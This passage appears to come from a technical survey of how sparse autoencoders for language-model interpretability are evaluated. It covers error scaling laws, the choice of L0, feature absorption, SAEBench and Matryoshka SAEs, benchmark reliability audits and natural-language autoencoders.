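
The constants are α = −0.50, β_k = 0.26, β_n = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085, and the logarithms are natural. The first term falls as the SAE gets wider. The second term doesn't contain n, so it is a floor. With k = 32, the first term is 0.22 at 131,072 latents and 0.10 at 16.8 million, and the floor is 0.20. The same calculation for k = 128 gives the second column.

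| Total latents | Error at k = 32 | Error at k = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 16.8 million | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Floor | 0.20 | 0.18 |

At k = 32, making the SAE 128 times as wide removes a little over a quarter of the error. Halving the remaining gap to the error floor would take another 70-fold increase in width, to more than a billion latents. Quadrupling k at the smaller width removes about two-thirds as much error as the 128-fold increase in width. The law applies only when k is small, since reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches the length of the activation vector. The figures also don't apply to other models. Within the GPT-4 family, SAEs had to be wider to reach the same error on larger language models.

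Gao's team were unsure there should be a floor on the error, but including one made the fits substantially better. They suggest that activations may contain other kinds of structure. The extreme case would be unstructured noise, which a wider SAE could hardly model any better. The floor is consistent with the nonlinear error reported by Engels and colleagues, which in some layers did not shrink with width. However, the floor is an extrapolation, since even at 16.8 million latents the predicted error is 1.5 times the floor.

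OpenAI's team also doubted that comparing errors across widths is fair. An SAE is meant to find useful latents, but a wider one can reach a lower error simply because its code can carry more information. Picking one latent out of 131,072 takes 17 bits, and picking one out of 16.8 million takes 24. Thirty-two active latents can therefore carry up to 544 bits at the smaller width and 768 at the larger, not counting their strengths.

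The frontier becomes meaningless at infinite width. An SAE with infinitely many latents could have one for every possible activation, with only one active at a time. Its L0 would be 1 and its reconstruction perfect, so no other SAE could have a better frontier. But it would explain nothing, because it would give each activation its own label without breaking it into parts. The k-means clustering described earlier is a finite version of this SAE. Gao and colleagues add that with their way of initializing TopK SAEs, an infinitely wide one would be optimal before any training.

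### Whether there is a correct L0

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that the frontier can favour the wrong SAE even at ordinary widths. They argue that L0 has a correct value, the number of features present on an average token, and that an SAE with a lower L0 learns the wrong directions. Plotting fidelity against L0, by contrast, suggests that any low value is equally legitimate.

For example, suppose features A and B are at right angles, both have strength 1, and B is present 80% of the time when A is. The SAE may use only one latent. If that latent represents A alone, the reconstruction misses B whenever it is present, and the average squared error is 0.8. If the latent outputs A plus 0.8 of B, the error is 0.04 when B is present and 0.64 when it is absent, for an average of 0.16. The mixed latent gives a much better reconstruction even though it describes the features less accurately.

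Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this on synthetic activations whose true features they knew. One dataset had 50 features, with 11 active on average. An SAE trained with an L0 of 11 recovered all 50. At an L0 of 18 some latents mixed features but many were still correct, while at an L0 of 5 every latent mixed features. They then built an SAE with exactly the right directions and restricted it to an L0 of 5. Its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE with the wrong directions. A researcher who chose the SAE with the lower error at this L0 would therefore have rejected the correct one.

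Negative correlations between features also distort the latents. In a smaller test with five features, one feature tended to be absent when the others were present. The SAE started from the correct solution, but training it with an L0 of 1.8, where the correct value was 2, made the latents for the other features each pick up a negative amount of that feature. Most topics in language rarely occur together, so a latent for French poetry could end up containing a little "not Harry Potter".

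For real language models, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a sign of mixing that doesn't require knowing the true features. They subtract the decoder's offset from each activation in a batch and measure how far the result extends along every latent's decoder direction. This value should be near zero on most tokens for a clean latent, because its feature is usually absent, but it will often be higher for a mixed latent, because one of the features mixed into it is present. They sort all the values in the batch from highest to lowest and take the one at position n times the number of tokens, where n is well above any plausible L0. Setting n to about half the autoencoder's width worked best for language models. Their estimate of the correct L0 is the one at which this value is lowest. On the synthetic data the estimate was 11, which is the true value.

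On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, the estimate was an L0 of 200–250. SAEs near this L0 also did best at sparse probing, which tests how well a few latents can predict a known property of the text. Most of the public SAEs the two researchers surveyed had an L0 below 100. The target L0s in Gemma Scope 2 are also all below 200, and *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends SAEs with an L0 of 30–60 for most users. The gap between this recommendation and the estimate is large enough to be worth testing, though the estimate comes from a different model and so doesn't prove the recommendation wrong.

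The evidence for real models is weaker than for synthetic data. It covers only three layers of two small models, and its main support is agreement with sparse probing, which is also a stand-in for correct features. On layer 5 of Gemma-2-2b the curve had no clear minimum, so the researchers looked for the point just before it rises sharply at low L0. The method also requires training a range of SAEs. An automatic version that adjusts L0 during training worked well on synthetic data but needed a lot of tuning on language models. A single L0 may not suit every latent, since some latents seemed cleaner at an L0 of 750 than at 200 while others seemed more mixed.

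The synthetic experiments suggest that starting too high is safer than starting too low when the right L0 is uncertain. SAEs whose L0 came down from 20 to the correct 11 during training still learned the right features, but those that started at 2 never fully recovered.

Huang and colleagues found that rare latents respond less consistently to paraphrases when k is larger. They measured how often a latent that is active on one text stays active on a paraphrase, using nine combinations of width and k. For rare latents, which fire on 0.5–5% of activations, the rate fell from 64.5% at k = 32 to 49.7% at k = 128. Width made almost no difference. The likely cause is that, with a larger k, the last latent to make TopK's cutoff and the first to miss it more often have nearly equal scores, so a small change in wording can swap them.

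This doesn't directly contradict Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, because a latent can be stable and still mix features. Some rare latents may also track particular wordings, and those should switch off when the text is paraphrased. Stability alone is a poor guide to an SAE's quality, because it can be higher when the SAE has barely trained. At the smallest width, with k = 32, stability was 80% after 200,000 training tokens and 65% after 10 million.

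## Testing whether better scores mean better features

An SAE does well on all three scores if it describes activations accurately with few latents, so the scores measure compression. People who use SAEs want latents that match the features a language model represents. They hope good compression will produce such latents, but sometimes it produces latents that don't match.

### Feature absorption

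The conflict is clearest when one feature implies another. Suppose a model represents the word "pig" as the sum of a "mammal" direction and a "pig" direction, at right angles and each with strength 1. An SAE with a separate latent for each feature needs two active latents on this word. Another SAE could point its pig latent along the sum of the two directions and leave its mammal latent off. It would reconstruct the word equally well with one active latent, so its L0 would be lower. Its L1 penalty would also be lower, because with decoder columns of length one, the single latent has an activation of about 1.41, while the activations of the two separate latents add up to 2.

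This is called feature absorption. The mammal latent now fires on mammals other than pigs, so anyone who uses it to find mammals will miss the pigs. The gaps can be arbitrary. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) describe a latent for words starting with S that fires on 95% of them and misses the rest for no apparent reason. Someone who looked only at the texts that activate this latent would not notice the gap.

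### OpenAI's additional tests

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI wrote in 2024 that a better trade-off between sparsity and fidelity was not the end goal, and they added three tests of the latents themselves. For the first test, they collected 61 datasets that label texts with a yes-or-no property, such as whether the sentiment is positive. They tried to predict each property from every latent separately and kept the best result for each property.

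Another test looked for short token patterns that predict when a latent fires. It measured how many of the latent's activations the pattern predicted and how many of its predictions were false positives. An earlier automated test mostly ignored false positives, so it gave a high score to the explanation "stop" for a latent that fires only at the end of phrases like "don't stop" and "can't stop".

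The last test removed one latent at a time and measured how widely the effect spread across the model's scores for possible next tokens. In GPT-2 small, removing a latent affected the equivalent of 10–14% of those scores, compared with 60% for removing one coordinate of the residual stream.

SAEs with more latents generally did better on all three tests. Raising the number of active latents, k, made the token-pattern explanations worse. It improved the other two results until k approached the length of the activation vector, when both got worse even though reconstruction was easier. The team called its probe test "quite noisy" and acknowledged that it depends on strong assumptions about which features are natural.

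### SAEBench and Matryoshka SAEs

Karvonen's group then built SAEBench, a larger set of tests whose results the website Neuronpedia hosts. They trained over 200 SAEs with seven architectures on the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. The SAEs had about 4,000 to 65,000 latents and L0 values from 20 to 1,000. SAEBench has eight metrics:

| Metric | How it works |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Researchers splice in the reconstruction and compare the damage with zero ablation. |
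| Automated interpretability | A language model describes a latent, then uses the description to predict which texts activate it. |
| Sparse probing | A simple classifier tries to detect a known concept from the few latents most closely related to it. |
| Feature absorption | The test looks for words on which the main latents for a first letter fail and other latents compensate. |
| RAVEL | Researchers edit latents to change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, and check that other facts about Paris survive. |
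| Unlearning | Researchers suppress latents related to biology and check that the model gets worse at biology questions but not at other subjects. |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | A classifier has learned to confuse two concepts, such as profession and gender, and researchers remove the latents for the unwanted one to see whether it improves. |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Researchers remove the latents for one class and check that only the classifier for that class gets worse. |

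The most striking results came from Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls. A small group of latents has to reconstruct the activation on its own, so does a larger group that includes the small one, and so on. This discourages absorption because if the smallest group has no pig latent, its mammal latent has to fire on pigs.

The Matryoshka SAEs ranked fifth of the seven architectures on loss recovered at an L0 below 100, behind BatchTopK (which applies the TopK limit across a batch of tokens), TopK, JumpReLU and Gated. But in the usual L0 range of 40 to 200, they did best on absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP, five of the eight metrics, with a margin of 30–40% on SCR and absorption. Widening the other architectures from 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved loss recovered but increased absorption, and made most of them worse on SCR. Widening the Matryoshka SAEs increased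 absorption only slightly and generally improved SCR.

Karvonen and colleagues concluded that the sparsity–fidelity curve is "necessary but not sufficient" for judging SAEs, and their results support this. ReLU SAEs recovered the least loss and also did worse than every other architecture on absorption, SCR, RAVEL and TPP, so a large deficit on the curve did indicate worse performance on other metrics. Among the better architectures, the order on the curve was a poor guide to the order on those metrics. The Matryoshka advantage often vanished at an L0 above 200, and on SCR it did not appear in Pythia-160M, perhaps because such a small model represents the tested concepts only weakly.

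### SAEs with random parts

If a metric detects learned features, an SAE prevented from learning them should score badly. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested this by keeping parts of SAEs at or near their random initial values during training. In a frozen-decoder SAE, the latents' directions stay random and only the encoder learns. In a frozen-encoder SAE, the encoder's directions stay random, while the activation thresholds and the decoder learn. In a soft-frozen decoder SAE, the decoder can also learn, but each of its directions must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

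Korznikov and colleagues compared the frozen and soft-frozen SAEs with ordinary ones on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. At an L0 of 160, an ordinary JumpReLU SAE explained 85% of the variance. The soft-frozen version explained 79%, the version with a frozen encoder 60% and the version with a frozen decoder 58%. On automated interpretability, a soft-frozen BatchTopK SAE scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary one. On sparse probing with a single latent, even an SAE with a fully frozen decoder matched the ordinary one at an L0 of 225, where both scored 0.70. The researchers suggest that among tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with any given concept by chance.

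The soft-frozen latents are far from random, so their results are less damaging than they look. A cosine of 0.8 lets each direction turn by up to 37 degrees, which is enough to give it a cosine of about 0.6 with a direction chosen by training. Two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional residual stream typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The fully frozen SAEs did much worse on variance explained, and the frozen decoder scored only 0.57–0.62 on RAVEL, compared with 0.72–0.74 for ordinary SAEs. These two metrics therefore separate learned directions from random ones, though single-latent probing barely does. The team presents its results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs and doesn't claim that SAEs in general have failed.

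Its synthetic experiment is stronger evidence against relying on variance explained. The team generated activations of 100 numbers each from 3,200 known features, with an average of 20 active at a time, and gave the SAEs the correct width and L0. Four architectures all explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7–9%. Some features were much more common than others, and nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. The percentages may not carry over to language models, since this test packs many active features into few dimensions and makes them independent of one another. But it shows that SAEs with the same variance explained can differ fivefold in how many true features they find.

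### Google DeepMind's negative results

Another way to judge SAEs is to use them for a task that is useful in itself. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried this in 2025 by detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. They trained classifiers on some jailbreaks (wordings designed to get past a model's safety training) and tested them on others. They expected classifiers based on a few SAE latents to generalise well, because these would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

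The simpler method, a linear probe, did better than the classifiers built on SAE latents. A linear probe is a classifier trained directly on the activations, and it scored above 0.999 on the new data, where 1 is perfect. Classifiers using a single latent could not fit the training data. Those using about 20 latents fitted it and worked on similar prompts, but did clearly worse on the new data. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap.

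The team also trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions. With the original SAEs, the score fell by only 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompts but by 0.048 on the new ones. The reconstructions had therefore lost information that mattered for this task, which can happen even when the average error is small.

DeepMind's team decided to give fundamental SAE research lower priority and explore other methods. They did not consider SAEs useless, as they had used their own to find a flaw in the data, where only the harmless examples contained questions. But they recommended that future SAE research focus much less on improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction and more on the faults that limit SAEs in practice. The experiment does not show whether the SAEs failed to learn a feature for harmful intent or whether the model has no such single feature.

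Other results support the weak evidence from one failed task. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods without SAEs could match the apparent successes of SAEs, such as spotting poor data. A companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, says that reconstruction loss "may not be a great proxy" for useful tasks.

Smith and colleagues also found a weakness in automated interpretability scores, which usually give every latent equal weight. An SAE could have an excellent average even if a small group of unreadable latents did all the reconstruction, as long as a huge number of others each detected one pair of words. Smith and colleagues recommend weighting each latent by how often it fires. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) examined hundreds of real SAEs and found a milder version of the problem. In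 some that looked good on existing metrics, the latents that contributed most to the total activation were less interpretable and more redundant than the rest.

### Testing SAEBench itself

If the three scores are inadequate, their replacements need testing too. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited most of SAEBench, which he had helped develop. He also audited sae-probes, a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five.

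He began by scoring the same SAE five times with different random seeds, so any variation had to come from the metric. The standard deviation was 0.2% of the average score for sae-probes, 4–6% for SCR, and 23% for TPP when it removed 50 latents. When SCR removed 500 latents, the average score was only 0.351, and two SAEs' scores would have to differ by 0.086 for a single run of each to reliably tell them apart.

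Next he scored SAEs at many points during training. A useful metric should generally rise as an SAE learns, but the 500-latent versions of TPP and SCR fell. He also trained four similar Matryoshka variants three times each. Only seven of 34 measurements distinguished the variants with confidence: four measures of reconstruction, two settings of sae-probes and RAVEL's combined score. Mean squared error separated SAEs more clearly and consistently than any other metric. On several of the other measurements, including common settings of SCR and TPP, a different variant scored best in each of the three training runs.

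But a metric that gives steady results isn't necessarily valid. A score equal to an SAE's width would never vary between runs and would perfectly separate wide SAEs from narrow ones, but it wouldn't measure how good their latents are. Mean squared error is also very repeatable, yet in the experiments on incorrect L0 described earlier, it was consistently lower, and so better, for an SAE with wrong directions than for one with the right ones.

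To test whether better scores mean better features, Chanin used SynthSAEBench-16k, an artificial model whose 16,384 true features are known. Many of them belong to hierarchies, in which a feature can be active only when its parent is. He trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 latents each, covering five architectures and seven L0 values. For each SAE, he measured how closely the decoder directions matched the true features and how accurately the latents fired. He also built a perfect SAE by giving it the 4,096 most common features and their exact activations.

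The perfect SAE scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained ones, even at the standard setting of ten removed latents. At that setting, SCR had a correlation of 0.65 with the quality of the directions, but in variations of the artificial model the correlation ranged from −0.10 to 0.90. With 500 latents removed, the correlation was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to score worse. TPP at its standard setting had almost no correlation with the quality of the directions. Chanin advises against using either metric.

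Sparse probing did best, with correlations of 0.48 to 0.87 on tasks that combined several features the SAEs had room to learn. It is less useful for comparing good SAEs. When a classifier could use 16 latents to detect one feature, nearly every trained SAE exceeded 99% accuracy, although the match between their directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

Two of the five metrics on which Matryoshka SAEs had led are therefore unreliable. Matryoshka SAEs still lead on absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing, but Chanin did not audit the absorption metric, and he could not check RAVEL or automated interpretability on artificial activations because both need real language. His results on training and on validity also come from only one real model and one family of artificial ones.

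### Evidence that better reconstruction can help

Korznikov's synthetic SAEs found mainly the most common features. That is a failure if the goal is to find every feature, but wider SAEs might find the rarer ones too. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that every activation is a sparse sum of fixed underlying features. Under further conditions, including a suitable L0, they prove that any SAE whose squared error is within a constant factor of the best possible recovers the most common features, and that wider SAEs recover more features.

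More exactly, let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which feature i is present, with the features ranked from most to least common. An SAE with m latents is certain to recover feature i if

pᵢ ≥ C · (pₘ₊₁ + pₘ₊₂ + …)

where C is a constant. The feature must be common compared with everything too rare to fit in the SAE. This is a modest guarantee. If frequency falls with the square of rank, 10,000 latents guarantee only something like the top 100 features, depending on C, though simulated SAEs recovered far more. The theorem doesn't contradict the earlier failures. An SAE with too low an L0 breaks its conditions, and so, probably, do 3,200 features crowded into 100 dimensions.

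Peng and colleagues tested the theory with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a close match in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different datasets shared 26–59% of their directions, while the directions found by principal component analysis, a standard method that does not look for sparsity, usually had almost no overlap across datasets.

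In some cases, absorption-like losses reversed as the SAEs grew. The best latent for texts beginning with "a" got worse at first, because latents for beginnings such as "ab" and "ap" took over some of those texts, but it recovered at the largest widths. The dip disappeared when the narrower SAEs could use as many active latents as the widest, which suggests that too low an L0 had caused it.

Agreement between SAEs shows that their features are repeatable, but two SAEs can share a mistake. Agreement may also be lowest among the most important latents. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares SAEs trained with different random seeds on five language models. On average, 47–63% of all latents recurred between runs, but only 5–11% of the 50 most important ones did. The paper attributes this to extremely large activation values, which create one dominant direction that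 each SAE divides among a different set of latents.

A method that replaces latents with text provides more direct evidence that reconstruction can improve explanations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of language models at Anthropic. One model describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Both first learn from summaries of the text, which gives a variance explained of about 0.3–0.4. Further training raises it to 0.6–0.8 by rewarding accurate reconstruction, with a penalty that helps keep the descriptions readable.

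The team tested the descriptions on five tasks with known answers, such as inferring a user's occupation. Results improved during training for all three Claude models, though sometimes only slightly. On one classification task, accuracy for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. Variance explained was a poorer guide to task performance when comparing different models. The descriptions for Opus 4.6 explained the least variance throughout but did best on four of the five tasks. Differences between the models make that comparison hard to interpret.

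As reconstruction improved, the writing in the descriptions got worse, and they kept making false claims about the input text at about the same, substantial rate. When the researchers deleted individual claims, removing a true one increased the reconstruction error more on average than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show reliably whether any single claim was true.
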